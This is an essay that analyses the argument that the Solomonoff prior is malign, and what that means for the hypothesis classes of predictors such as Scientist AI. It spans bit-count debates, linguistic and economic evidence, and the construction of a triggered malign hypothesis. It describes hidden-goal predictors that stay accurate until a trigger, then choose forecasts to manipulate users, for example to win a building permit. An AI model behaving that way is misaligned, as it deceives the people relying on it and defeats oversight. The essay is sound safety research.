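Some invented figures show why $C$ might be large. Choosing one planet out of $10^{24}$ takes 80 bits, choosing a square metre on a planet the size of Earth takes 49, and choosing one second out of 14 billion years takes 59. The total is 188 bits, not counting any instructions for reading the camera's electronics. If the agents care about a billion predictors, $T$ is 30 bits, so $R$ and $W$ can total up to 158 bits before the honest program becomes the shorter one.

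The saving comes from ignoring almost every place a program could read from, since nobody gains anything by imitating the data from a random patch of ocean floor. Xu describes the same saving in terms of probabilities. The agents might concentrate on the one universe in a million, or in a billion, whose programming language makes their own universe short to describe, which saves 20 to 30 bits. Concentrating on the one decision in a thousand that is important saves another 10 bits. Discussions of the argument call this saving the *anthropic update*. It is a reason for $T$ to be small, so subtracting it from the agents' total as well would count it twice.

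Xu also estimates that the observations behind an important decision contain at least a million bytes of information, much more than the 1,000 bytes or less needed to specify a universe. This is weaker evidence, because a million bytes of observations may compress to far less, and the agents' program still has to be shorter than the best honest alternative.

The critic's best argument concerns that rival. An honest program doesn't have to find the camera by its coordinates. It could search simple universes for places where someone is using a predictor to make an important decision, and then choose one of those. That gives it the anthropic update without any agents. Both programs still have to choose this camera from the list, so $T$ appears on both sides and drops out. The critic then estimated what remains:

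| What the program has to specify | Bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not started before they can control it | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control it | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to turn on the predictor's users | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total with agents** | **96** | |
| **Direct search for important predictors, without agents** | **30** | **18–100** |

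On these figures the honest program is 66 bits shorter, which gives it about $7 \times 10^{19}$ times the weight.

Christiano objects to the first three rows. He would replace them with a program that scans universes for a pattern that a civilisation could deliberately make as a beacon. He thinks it extremely likely that such a pattern is easier to specify than "a predictor whose decisions matter". The critic agrees that this would save a significant number of bits and tentatively puts the two searches within 8 to 15 bits of each other. Christiano also points out that the fourth and fifth rows together imply only one civilisation in a million attempts the manipulation, which he finds surprisingly low, though defensible.

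I don't think either side wins this exchange. The low ends of the critic's ranges for the agents add up to 47 bits, well below the high end for the direct search, so either side could be right even on the critic's own estimates. A ten-bit advantage is enough to give one of two competing hypotheses 99.9% of the weight, and nobody can estimate these quantities to within ten bits.

A simpler objection is that a program that predicts correctly and later turns malign must be longer than one that just predicts correctly. That is true of Switch in the tea example, which needed extra bits to change its behaviour on day seven. Xu replies that the agents' program contains no such instruction, because it specifies a universe whose inhabitants decide when to stop being accurate. A later section discusses the different case of an honest predictor with an added trigger.

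### The price of locating the observer

Much of $C$ goes to specifying information that seems obvious. A predictor's designers know that it runs on a computer and gets its data from sensors, but the Solomonoff mixture gives no special preference to programs that reflect these facts. Wyeth notes that, under the prior, the data might come from the inside of a star or a random dust cloud, so an honest program needs bits to specify that they come from a robot or a brain. The agents save most of those bits because they only look for decision makers.

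This changed Wyeth's mind about the argument. He had thought that if the mixture gives weight to being in a simulation, people should too, so there is no attack. But if some of that weight arises because the mixture doesn't account for its own existence, the agents are exploiting a mistake.

Wyeth's essay also quotes Wei Dai's version of the bit count, in which two civilisations live under the same laws of physics. One uses the predictor, and the other runs a trillion physical reconstructions of the first one's planet. Locating any one of the reconstructions takes about as many bits as locating the original, so together they have about a trillion times its weight. The predictor should then expect visible interference from the simulators at any moment.

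Years without interference should count as evidence against a simulation of this kind. Wyeth argues that moments simple enough to be worth targeting become rarer over time, so the predictor should eventually learn that it isn't in such a simulation, though this could take many years. Wei Dai replies that the simulators can keep restarting from an up-to-date copy in which nothing has happened yet.

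Wyeth is undecided about whether the argument's logic holds, but he guesses that the mixture probably isn't malign in practice. For the mixture to be malign, the other universe has to be simple, produce life fairly quickly, have a great deal of spare computing power, and contain beings who care strongly about universes they can never visit.

The obvious repair is a predictor that treats itself as part of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* partly provides this, since its agents predict their own actions as well as their observations. But the universal version of these agents still starts from a Solomonoff prior. Predicting one's own actions doesn't by itself reduce the number of bits needed to specify where in the universe one's observations come from, so it doesn't remove the malign agents' advantage. A prior that removed this advantage would weaken step 5 without affecting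 the first four steps.

Vanessa Kosoy, in a review on the same page as Xu's essay, argues that the problem isn't specific to the Solomonoff prior. Kosoy says it requires a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the predictor's own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out what kinds of civilisations simple universes tend to produce. A powerful predictor on ordinary hardware might work this out without running any universes, so Kosoy thinks a robust defence has to change how hypotheses refer to observations.

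One commenter replied that they found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this kind. A Bayesian mixture doesn't limit its confidence in this way unless its designer builds that in, and Kosoy expects the malign hypotheses to lead by so much that an ordinary safety margin wouldn't help. That expectation depends on the same unsettled bit count.

### The same argument without short programs

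David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) barely relies on description length. In his example, humanity is deciding whether to fight a neighbouring alien civilisation or give in to its territorial demands, and asks an honest, superintelligent oracle which choice the president will approve of ten years later. On any normal calculation, the oracle should answer war.

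The oracle then reasons that simulating an oracle at a moment like this takes little compute, so there may be millions of simulated oracles for every real one. It concludes that the most likely simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. They would show a simulated oracle a president who approves if it advises surrender and disapproves if it advises war. Since the oracle is probably in a simulation, it predicts that advising surrender will lead to approval. The real humans follow its advice and lose their territory.

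This version relies on large numbers of simulations, where Christiano's relies on short programs. Matolcsi regards the Solomonoff prior as one way of assigning weights when the universe is infinite and counting simulations no longer makes sense. The simulation argument avoids the worry about whether anyone can simulate an uncomputable predictor, because the oracle and the simulators only have to make reasonable guesses about each other. It also depends on the claim that most oracles in this position are simulated, and there is no evidence for or against that claim.

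The case is a good test of the definition of malignity because whether the hypothesis is malign depends on whether the oracle is in a simulation, and the oracle's observations up to that point are the same either way. In a simulation, the simulators decide what the oracle will see, so the hypothesis describes agents who control the predicted event, as in the example of the general and the bridges. If the oracle is in the real world, the simulators have no control over the president's opinion, so the hypothesis is malign.

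Matolcsi mainly argues that the humans asked for the wrong quantity. A decision in the real world may affect a whole region of space, whereas a decision in a low-compute simulation affects very little. Someone who weighs outcomes by their importance would therefore act as if the situation were real, even if they believed it probably wasn't. That may be good advice for a person making decisions, but it doesn't fix a system whose job is to report probabilities. Weighting its reports by what is at stake would introduce the kind of preference among outcomes that Scientist AI is designed to avoid.

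### What follows for a class of all programs

A class of all programs must include malign ones, because it contains every computable planner, and some of these fit the data while choosing their predictions for their own ends. This holds even if life never evolves in the Game of Life and no civilisation ever cares about predictors, because somebody could write such a program by hand. Christiano's argument adds a reason to think that some malign programs are short enough to affect predictions. Whether they are depends on a difference in description length that nobody can compute and that changes with the programming language.

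The bound on prediction error is only partly reassuring. If the true rule is deterministic and 500 bits long, the mixture's total logarithmic loss is at most $500 \ln 2$, or about 347. Giving the true outcome a probability of one in a thousand adds 6.9 to the loss, so the bound allows 50 such errors. The hypotheses responsible for each error would lose most of their weight. But, as a commenter on Wyeth's essay pointed out, a hypothesis with goals can wait indefinitely before making a false prediction, and one false prediction at the right moment might be enough.

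Several people in the debate doubt that this matters outside theory. The title of Charlie Steiner's 2022 post, listed in LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, accepts that the prior is malign but says it's "not a big deal". Matolcsi expects more ordinary problems with oracles to come first. Their doubts are reasonable, since the programs in Christiano's argument have to run a universe until it produces a civilisation, and then run that civilisation's research into other universes, which no physical computer could do. A limit on running time might exclude these programs, but a strict enough limit would also exclude a full simulation of our own universe, which is the honest hypothesis in the bit count.

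Christiano's argument does not need human data either. The camera could point at a rain gauge, as long as someone used the forecasts to make an important decision. All five steps would still hold, because the planners come from the breadth of the class. The argument therefore bears on the dilemma only to the extent that explaining human data requires a class nearly this broad.

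## How much expressive power human data require

Christiano's argument applies to a class of nearly all programs. According to the first premise of the dilemma, explaining human data requires a class roughly that broad, because no narrow class contains a correct account of what people say and do. The plausibility of this premise depends on what the class has to achieve. A designer might want it to reproduce the existing record exactly, to predict what people do in familiar situations about as well as possible, or to predict what they do in situations nobody has recorded. These goals require very different amounts of expressive power, and most of the evidence about people concerns familiar situations.

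### Three things to ask of a class

Any hypothesis class that can write out a list can reproduce a record exactly, but doing so is nearly worthless. If the record is a million yes-or-no choices, a hypothesis that lists them all gives the record a probability of 1, but the list takes about a million bits, so its prior weight is around $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. The Coin hypothesis from the tea example has a prior weight of 1/8 and gives the record a probability of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. When we multiply prior by likelihood, the list does no better than tossing a coin, and it doesn't predict the next choice.

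A table with one row per situation is enough to predict people's answers in familiar situations. If people keep facing the same 50 lotteries, the average past answer to each lottery is about the best available forecast of the next answer. This table needs only 50 numbers and no planner, but it can't predict answers to a new lottery.

Expressive power matters much more in new situations, because the class has to contain a rule that connects old cases to new ones. The Bayesian guarantee requires the strictest form of this, since a correct hypothesis must give the right probabilities for whatever people do next, even in unprecedented situations.

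### Grammar

Linguists have studied the expressive power that language needs since the 1950s, when Noam Chomsky began sorting languages by the kind of machine that can produce them. Each class in this table contains the classes above it:

| Class | Memory the machine needs | Example of a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed amount | a, aa, aaa, as in a string of adjectives |
| Context-free | A stack, which returns the latest item first | ab, aabb, aaabbb, as in nested "if … then" clauses |
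| Context-sensitive | A workspace that grows with the sentence | abc, aabbcc, aaabbbccc |
| All programs | Unlimited | Anything a computer can generate |

For a long time nobody could show that any human language lay beyond the context-free class. *Evidence Against the Context-Freeness of Natural Language* (Shieber, 1985) proved that Swiss German does. A Swiss German subordinate clause can put all its nouns first and then all its verbs in the same order. One of Shieber's examples, translated word for word, is "we the children Hans the house let help paint", meaning "we let the children help Hans paint the house". Each verb also fixes the case of its noun, with "let" requiring the accusative and "help" the dative. The article shows the case, and Swiss German uses articles before names too, so the wrong article before "Hans" makes the clause ungrammatical.

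Shieber replaced the words with letters and kept only the sentences of one particular shape. What remains is the pattern

$$a^m b^n c^m d^n$$

with $m$ nouns for "let", $n$ nouns for "help", and then the matching numbers of the two verbs. A stack can't check this. When the verbs begin, the "help" nouns are on top, but the machine first has to match the "let" nouns underneath. Neither of Shieber's simplifications can take a context-free language out of the context-free class, so Swiss German can't have been in that class to begin with.

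The data came from four native speakers, who separately judged 62 clauses and agreed on the vast majority, though Shieber concedes that this was not a controlled experiment. Dutch has the same word order but lacks the case marking. Kallmeyer and Bladier (2018) explain in *Parsing Beyond CFG* that one can therefore shuffle most of the Dutch nouns and still have a grammatical sentence, and a stack only has to check that there are as many nouns as verbs.

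This places human syntax above the context-free class, though perhaps only slightly. Shieber notes that a machine can still parse the Swiss German construction in time proportional to the sentence's length, and that the proof doesn't show that grammars need the full power of the context-sensitive class.

The proof also assumes that clauses can nest without limit. If they stopped at a hundred levels, the construction would be context-free. Shieber rejects such a limit because the same reasoning would make every human language finite. A designer has less reason to reject it, since nobody will ever write a sentence with a hundred levels. However, adding a limit to a rule usually makes its description longer.

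In *One model for the learning of language* (2022), Yang and Piantadosi tried the broadest possible class. Their hypotheses are all the programs built from about twenty simple operations, such as joining strings, flipping a weighted coin and calling another program. Together these operations can express any computation. The learner initially gives longer programs less weight, and it sees only correct sentences. One program it found writes an "a", flips a coin to decide whether to run itself again, and then writes a "b", which produces strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb.

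The learner found a suitable program for almost all of the 74 artificial languages it was tested on, often from fewer than ten sentences. For the pattern abc, aabbcc, aaabbbccc, it needed about 10 examples, whereas a learner that memorised what it saw needed about 100,000. A simplified English grammar with embedded clauses took a few hundred. The learner had trouble with the language of all strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in any order, and it only approximated the system of English auxiliary verbs. The scoring was fairly lenient, since for most languages it compared only the 25 most common strings.

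These results show that a learner can acquire grammar using a class of all programs, but not that grammar requires such a class. The successful programs are a few lines long and contain nothing that resembles a planner.

But they do suggest that the hierarchy of grammar classes is a poor guide to where a designer should limit the hypothesis class. Languages were harder to learn when their shortest programs were longer, and some regular languages were harder than some context-sensitive ones. A limit at a particular level of the hierarchy would remove many short programs and keep many long ones. Yang and Piantadosi also point out that a larger class can be simpler to specify. They compare it to the library in Jorge Luis Borges's story that holds every possible book. "All possible books" is a much shorter description than the text of a typical book. Similarly, "all programs" is a short specification,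 and a designer who wants to leave some programs out has to specify which.

### Meaning

Yang and Piantadosi's learner never learns what sentences mean, which it would need to do to predict real text well. In separate work on language models, Piantadosi mentions questions that depend on knowledge of the world, such as what "it" refers to when a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big. Grammar allows either answer, so a reader has to know that large things don't fit into small ones. Language models answered over 90% of such questions correctly several years ago.

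Predicting some text requires computation as well as knowledge. A programming textbook may show a program and then its output. The program could be any that somebody had time to run, so a correct hypothesis has to be able to run all of them. Similarly, a chess column gives a position and then the winning move, and a mathematics paper states a theorem and then proves it. A project plan lists steps that somebody chose because they lead to a goal, so the best way to predict the next step is to work out what would achieve the goal.

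This supports the first premise much better than Swiss German does, but with two limits. People print only the results of computations they were able to run, so the class never needs unlimited running time. And one hypothesis with a built-in interpreter can run every program that appears in the text. The textbook therefore requires a hypothesis that can take any program as *input*, which is a weaker requirement than having every program in the class as a hypothesis.

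Nobody knows the rules by which people choose their words as well as they know the rules of a programming language. If somebody did, the second limit would settle the matter. Without that knowledge, a designer has to include many candidate rules and use the data to choose between them, which makes the class broader.

### Choices in the laboratory

Economists have measured how close small classes come to the best possible prediction of behaviour. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define a theory's *completeness* as the share of the achievable improvement over a naive forecast that the theory delivers:

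$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

Here each $E$ is an average error on data that nobody used for fitting.

They applied it to 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich, who had said what sure payment they would consider equal in value to each of 50 lotteries. The naive forecast is the lottery's average payout, with a squared error of 103.81. The best forecast comes from a table of the average answer to each lottery, with an error of 65.58. *Cumulative prospect theory*, in which people distort both the size of the prizes and the probabilities, has four adjustable numbers and an error of 67.38. Its completeness is

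$$\frac{103.81 - 67.38}{103.81 - 65.58} = \frac{36.43}{38.23} \approx 95\%$$

*Expected utility theory*, in which people distort the prizes but not the probabilities, manages only 11%.

So a class with four adjustable numbers predicts the average answer nearly as well as the prizes and odds allow. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, lists similar findings for three-outcome lotteries and for average cooperation rates in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, though flexible algorithms might do better with more data.

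Prospect theory's 95% completeness is relative to the best table, which itself removes only 37% of the naive error because different people give different answers to the same lottery. A predictor that knew each student's other answers could do better, which would lower the best achievable error and therefore prospect theory's completeness. Scientist AI is supposed to learn from a vast amount of text about people and their circumstances, so the best accuracy it could reach is far higher than that of a forecaster who sees only two prizes and a probability.

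Low completeness doesn't necessarily require a rich class either. Fudenberg and colleagues also asked people to make up sequences of eight coin tosses, and then predicted the last toss from the first seven. The better of two psychological theories was 24% complete. But there are only 128 possible sequences of seven tosses, so a table of 128 numbers can predict the last toss as well as any model can.

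A theory can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. To test for this, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, generate random behaviour that obeys a few basic rules, such as preferring better odds of the larger prize. They fit the theory to each generated dataset and divide its error by the naive forecast's error. The average of these ratios is the theory's *restrictiveness*. A score near 0 means the theory fits nearly any behaviour, and a score near 1 means it rules out most behaviour.

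They also applied both measures to 466 games in which each player picks one of three moves without knowing the other's choice. The models had to predict how often people would pick each move the first time they saw a game.

| Model | Adjustable numbers | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lotteries (gains only)** | | | |
| Prospect theory | 3 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Prospect theory, distorting only probabilities | 2 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
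| Expected utility | 1 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| **First play in games** | | | |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Noisy one-step reasoning | 1 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Noisy cognitive hierarchy | 2 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

In the cognitive hierarchy model, some players choose at random, others respond to random players, others respond to a mix of those two types, and so on. The one-step model drops everything after the first response. Each move $a$ has a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda u(a)}$, where $u(a)$ is the move's average payoff against an opponent who moves at random. The single parameter $\lambda$ sets how reliably players pick the better move.

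This matters for the dilemma because the one-step model contains a noisy planner, which compares possible moves by their expected results and favours the best one. So even a class with very little expressive power can contain a planner. This class has one adjustable number and rules out most conceivable behaviour. It contains no malign hypotheses, because its planner can only choose a move in the game being predicted. A broader class gives planners more freedom over what they choose and what goals their choices serve. A later section discusses classes that restrict all their agents to fixed forms like this one.

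Counting a theory's parameters doesn't measure its expressive power. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) compares two theories of risky choice with two parameters each. One distorts the value of money and the other distorts probabilities. Cueva measures each theory's flexibility, in bits of description length, by how well it could fit every possible dataset. On this measure, the theory that distorts probabilities is 4.7 bits more flexible. When Cueva generated data from the less flexible theory, standard methods that count parameters identified that theory only 48% of the time, compared with 99% for the method based on description length.

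How much a theory rules out also depends on its prior weights. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) treats a theory as a formula together with a probability distribution over its parameters, taken from earlier research. The formulas, which set the boundary of the hypothesis class, exclude little conceivable behaviour, while the distributions exclude most of what the formulas allow. Prospect theory with parameters drawn at random from its distribution, and not fitted to the new data, achieves 66% of the fitted version's completeness. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to admit malign hypotheses and keep their influence small, although Einsiedler's distributions rest on decades of experiments and nobody has comparable data on malign hypotheses.

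More data tend to favour broader classes. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices between pairs of gambles for 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They used neural networks to search whole classes of theories for the best member, and tested the results on about 1,000 problems that the networks had not seen. Accuracy is the share of problems for which the theory picks the gamble that most people chose:

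- **Expected utility**, with any distortion of the prizes: 81.41%
- **Prospect theory**, with any distortion of prizes and probabilities: 82.33%
- **An unconstrained network** that sees both gambles at once: 84.81%

The unconstrained network did better mainly because how much people value one gamble depends on what the other offers, which the simpler theories don't allow. On datasets as small as those from earlier experiments, theories written by people tended to beat the networks. Peterson and colleagues suspect that psychological theories have stayed simple partly because the datasets were small.

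They then built a theory that switches between two ways of valuing money and two ways of treating probabilities, depending on the problem. It reached 84.15%, nearly matching the unconstrained network, and needed less data. The gap between the simplest and broadest of these classes is 3.4 points, and a fairly small class closes most of it. This is encouraging for the search for an intermediate class, at least for choices between two gambles on a screen.

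A model can sometimes predict an agent's behavior despite being simpler than the agent seems to be. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) use artificial agents as hypotheses about people. In one task, a participant repeatedly chooses between two options and tries to learn which is rewarded more often. They prove that an agent with full Bayesian beliefs about the options makes exactly the same decisions as a simple rule that adjusts a running estimate after each reward, by an amount that changes over time. A hypothesis class that included the simple rule but no Bayesian agents would predict these choices equally well.

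### From separate experiments to people in general

Each of these theories covers one kind of task. Prospect theory, for example, doesn't predict how people learn or explore. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues tried to cover many tasks with one model in *Centaur* (2024), published in Nature in 2025. They fine-tuned a large language model on 160 psychology experiments written out in ordinary English, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. The resulting model predicted new participants' choices better than the specialised theories did in almost every experiment, and it also did well on some tasks with changed stories or rules.

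Critics question how far this extends. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues report in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur can recall 256 digits in a memory test in which people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the task descriptions with an instruction to choose a particular option. A person would have followed it, but Centaur often still gave the answers that participants had given in the original experiment. It had apparently learned patterns in the answers that don't depend on understanding the task.

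So Centaur is strong evidence that one broad hypothesis class can predict behavior in many familiar kinds of experiment, but weaker evidence that the class contains a correct account of people. Someone who had seen only Centaur's scores on held-out participants could not have told whether the class contains such an account or only predicts well.

### Markets, courts and AI systems

The data for a system like Scientist AI also include what groups of people do. How much more expressive power this requires depends on the inputs. Fudenberg and colleagues note that 55% accuracy is a striking success when predicting from past returns whether a stock will rise. Even the best possible forecast from past returns is so weak that a narrow hypothesis class loses little accuracy. If the inputs include company filings, news and traders' messages, better forecasts are possible, and the class has to cover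 what traders infer from the news and from each other's trades.

Some predictions depend on other predictions, as in a lawsuit. Suppose a plaintiff demands $100,000, both sides think the plaintiff has a 60% chance of winning, and a trial would cost each side $15,000. The plaintiff expects to net $45,000 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose $75,000, so both gain from any settlement between those amounts. To predict the settlement, a hypothesis needs to represent the lawyers' forecasts of the judge, who may be writing with an appeal court in mind. If the lawyers get the 60% from the predictor itself, its forecast affects the outcome, as in the bank run.

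The success of one-step reasoning in the games above may not carry over to people like lawyers and traders, who usually have a lot of practice at what they do, because the players were seeing each game for the first time. Fudenberg and colleagues suspect that models with deeper reasoning would do better for people who had played the same games several times.

Even so, people look only a few steps ahead in the games where researchers have measured their planning, as a later section describes. A class restricted to planning of that depth might therefore cover most of what people work out by themselves.

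It would not cover AI systems, which now write much of the text and software that a predictor would learn from. If a predictor could name every move of a strong chess engine in advance, anyone could play as well as the engine by making the predicted moves. A class that contains such a predictor therefore contains chess skill equal to the engine's. Similarly, a hypothesis that correctly predicts each change an AI agent makes during hours of fixing a large program must be able to find the fix.

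Predicting a chess engine's moves doesn't have to involve the same kind of planning the engine does. Some neural networks play excellent chess without looking ahead, because training has given them a good sense of which moves work. Such a shortcut would predict the engine's moves without a search. Coarse predictions take even less computation, since a beginner can be sure of losing to the engine without predicting any of its moves. But a shortcut helps only if it exists and is in the hypothesis class, and realizability requires the right probabilities for the moves as well as for the result.

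Description length is another difficulty, since writing out a network with 100 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes 1.6 trillion bits. For a deterministic rule of that length, the bound on total prediction loss is about 1.1 trillion, which is too large to offer any protection. A hypothesis could be far shorter if it described how developers trained the network and drew on text that the predictor already has. But it would have to repeat the training run before it could predict anything, so a class with a strict limit on running time would exclude it.

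The first premise is therefore weak when the data are choices between gambles and strong when they include code, litigation and the work of AI agents.

### Leaving people out of the data

Another response is to keep human data away from the system. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that researchers should put more effort into designs that avoid modelling people. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* includes one such design, STEM AI, which would learn only mathematics, science and engineering.

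Avoiding human data would most directly allow a narrower hypothesis class. A designer who only needs to predict how proteins fold or how alloys crack does not need hypotheses about what people want. A malign hypothesis would also be at a disadvantage, because its planner has to compare what people would do in response to different predictions, and that is difficult without information about them. Kumar and Garrabrant add that people could check such a system's work more independently, because it would have no model of what the checkers find convincing.

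But removing human data doesn't by itself remove any hypotheses. If the designer keeps a class of all programs, Christiano's argument still applies, even when the data are only rainfall. The proposal helps keep malign agents out of the class only if the designer also narrows it, and the designer has to justify the narrowing with knowledge of physics or chemistry.

Such a system would be much less useful. It could help to design a vaccine but couldn't predict whether people would take it. It also couldn't forecast an election, a war or the effects of a law, which are some of the things people most want an honest predictor for. And it would make a poor guardrail, because whether a recipe for a toxin leads to harm depends largely on who reads it and what they want.

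Physical data also reflect human behavior. Air-quality monitors record less nitrogen dioxide at weekends, when fewer people drive to work. Seismometers across the world recorded unusually quiet ground in the spring of 2020, because governments had told people to stay at home. Even the locations of the instruments reflect somebody's decision about what was worth measuring. A geologist studying earthquakes loses little by using a hypothesis class that leaves out people and treating these effects as noise. But such a class is misspecified, and its errors will be largest when people change their behavior.

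## From a model of a planner to a planner with its own ends

A hypothesis class for human data contains planners because people plan. Most of these planners only help to explain why a driver took a detour or why a lawyer settled. According to the third premise of the dilemma, the class must also contain hypotheses in which a planner chooses the predictions to serve its own ends. Including planners doesn't guarantee this. For example, the planner in the one-parameter model of first play in games isn't malign, because it can only choose moves. The premise also needs an assumption about how freely a hypothesis can recombine its parts.

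### The construction

Suppose a town council relies on a predictor. One hypothesis in the class, $h$, is an honest and accurate model of the town, including the river, the council, and a property developer who wants to build on the flood plain. To predict the developer's letters to the council, $h$ runs a planner. The planner takes a list of possible letters, uses $h$'s model of the council to estimate the effect of each, and returns the letter most likely to win a building permit.

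Two changes turn $h$ into a malign hypothesis:

1. **Re-aim the planner.** Give it a list of possible flood forecasts instead of possible letters. It then returns the forecast most likely to win the permit. The goal can stay as it is, or a different goal can replace it.
2. **Add a branch.** Output $h$'s own predictions until some trigger $T$ occurs, such as the council asking about the flood risk on that particular plain. After that, output whatever the planner picks.

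Call the result $m$. For a history $x$ and a goal $g$,

$$m(x) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } T \text{ has not occurred} \\ \text{the forecast } q \text{ that maximises } \mathbb{E}_h[\,g \mid \text{do}(\text{publish } q)\,] & \text{if } T \text{ has occurred} \end{cases}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the expected value according to $h$. This hypothesis is malign. It fits the record exactly as well as $h$ does, a planner picks its forecasts for what the council will do with them, and the river rises or falls regardless. The real developer may be perfectly honest and may never have heard of the predictor.

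A class is *closed* under an operation if applying the operation to members of the class always gives another member. The derivation needs an honest hypothesis, a planner, and closure under these two changes. A designer wants the first two in the class anyway, so closure is the only extra assumption. The class of all programs is closed under both changes, because every general-purpose programming language has "if" statements and lets a program call the same routine from several places.

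Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, use the same construction to prove a theorem. They study a common way of training language models, in which reinforcement learning pushes a model toward high reward while a penalty keeps it close to a base model that imitates people. In their idealised version, the base model is a Solomonoff mixture that has observed the actions of trusted humans. For every hypothesis $\nu$ about those humans, the class contains a partner $\nu'$. The partner makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event $E$, and then predicts that the humans will act to score almost as high as possible on a utility function $U$. Its extra length is at most

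$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\xi) + d$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest description. The number $v\xi$ is the target score multiplied by the probability that the mixture gives to the history, and the search for a good policy needs it as an input. The constant $d$ pays for a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements.

The trusted humans would never behave as $\nu'$ predicts. But an imitator does what it predicts the humans would do, so choosing a prediction because of its consequences amounts to choosing an action. The partner is therefore malign in the same sense as $m$.

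### What the changes cost

A simplicity prior charges $m$ for three things that $h$ doesn't need, which are the trigger, the changed goal, and the code that joins the pieces. Suppose the trigger takes 20 bits, which is enough to pick one condition from a list of a million. Suppose the goal takes 30 bits, which is enough to pick one person out of a billion that $h$ already models and borrow that person's goal. Leaving out the joining code, which would add a little more, the prior odds of $m$ against $h$ are

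$$\frac{w_m}{w_h} = 2^{-(20+30)} = 2^{-50} \approx \frac{1}{10^{15}}$$

As with Alternation and Switch in the tea example, data without the trigger leave these odds unchanged, however many observations there are. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) states the standard result that the posterior converges on the true theory if that theory has some prior weight and all the theories are distinct distributions. If the process that produces the data never produces the trigger, $h$ and $m$ are the same distribution over everything the learner will see, so the result doesn't guarantee that the learner can tell them apart.

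Once the trigger occurs, new evidence can quickly separate them, but by then the council has already read the forecast.

These odds depend on $m$ not needing extra bits for its planner. In a class where hypotheses can't reuse parts, $m$ would have to include a complete planner of its own. The longest part of a planner is its knowledge of the world, while the search itself takes little code. The Python expression `max(answers, key=score)`, which returns the answer with the highest score, is 23 characters long, or about 200 bits uncompressed. Looking several moves ahead takes a few more lines. Almost everything else is in `score`, which has to estimate what would happen after each answer, and an honest predictor of the town can already do that. Scientist AI's Predictor has to answer questions of this form, about what would follow from publishing a given number.

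The table gives the cost of $m$ in three classes, supposing that a world model takes 100,000 bits:

| What $m$ can reuse from $h$ | Extra bits | Odds against $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and world model | 50 | $10^{15}$ to 1 |
| World model only | 250 | $10^{75}$ to 1 |
| Nothing | 100,250 | $10^{30{,}178}$ to 1 |

All three classes contain $m$, so reuse makes no difference to admission. It makes an enormous difference to the weight.

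Human data push a class toward the top row. Suppose a planner with realistic human habits and blind spots takes 2,000 bits to specify, and each person's goal takes 30. A hypothesis about 1,000 people with a separate planner for each takes 2,030,000 bits, while one with a shared planner and a list of goals takes 32,000. The simplicity prior therefore strongly favours hypotheses with a general planning routine that accepts any goal, which is the part that $m$ needs. A hypothesis about rainfall does not need such a routine. This is the clearest way that human data, rather than the breadth of the class, make the problem worse.

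### The double penalty

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues replied to the worry about hidden goals by arguing that a theory containing them is penalized in two ways. The theory is longer, and ten extra bits reduce its prior probability by a factor of 1,024. Its predictions are also worse, because any change that adds agentic behaviour risks spoiling the fit to real data, and because the neural network that approximates the posterior never has enough computing power, so working out a long plan to take over would leave less for everything else. They add that the threat needs more research.

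The arithmetic of the length penalty is correct, and at 50 bits the penalty is far larger than 1,024. But their expectation that elaborate agentic behaviour would need many more than ten bits because it is elaborate is doubtful, since complicated behaviour can have a short description. For example, the rule for checkmate takes a few lines, yet a program that searches for checkmate plays long and subtle games. Likewise, a planner that deceives the council for years doesn't need a longer goal than one that deceives it once. Once a hypothesis can use a planner and a world model, the length penalty depends on the trigger and the goal, and hardly at all on how intricate the resulting plans are.

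A planner that predicts letters could be reused for other variables even if a theory is, as they describe it, a collection of causal variables, each with a few direct causes. In the version of Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues formalized in 2026, a causal model is a program that takes a variable and returns the rule for it. Such a program can use the same routine in the rules for many variables, and a prior that favours short programs gives it more weight when it does.

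The same paper contains a striking estimate of how rare coordinated harm should be. In the example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is

$$(10^{-2})^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and it concerns randomly initialised networks. But they also expect causal models that could sustain a difficult, harmful course of events to be rare under a broad prior, since most causal mechanisms lack the necessary coordination. Assuming independent errors is badly wrong for hypotheses like $m$, because one planner with one goal produces all 10,000 errors and the prior penalty for the planner applies only once. At 50 extra bits, $m$ has about $10^{-15}$ of the honest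 hypothesis's weight, which is tiny but still larger than the estimate assuming independence by a factor of nearly $10^{20{,}000}$.

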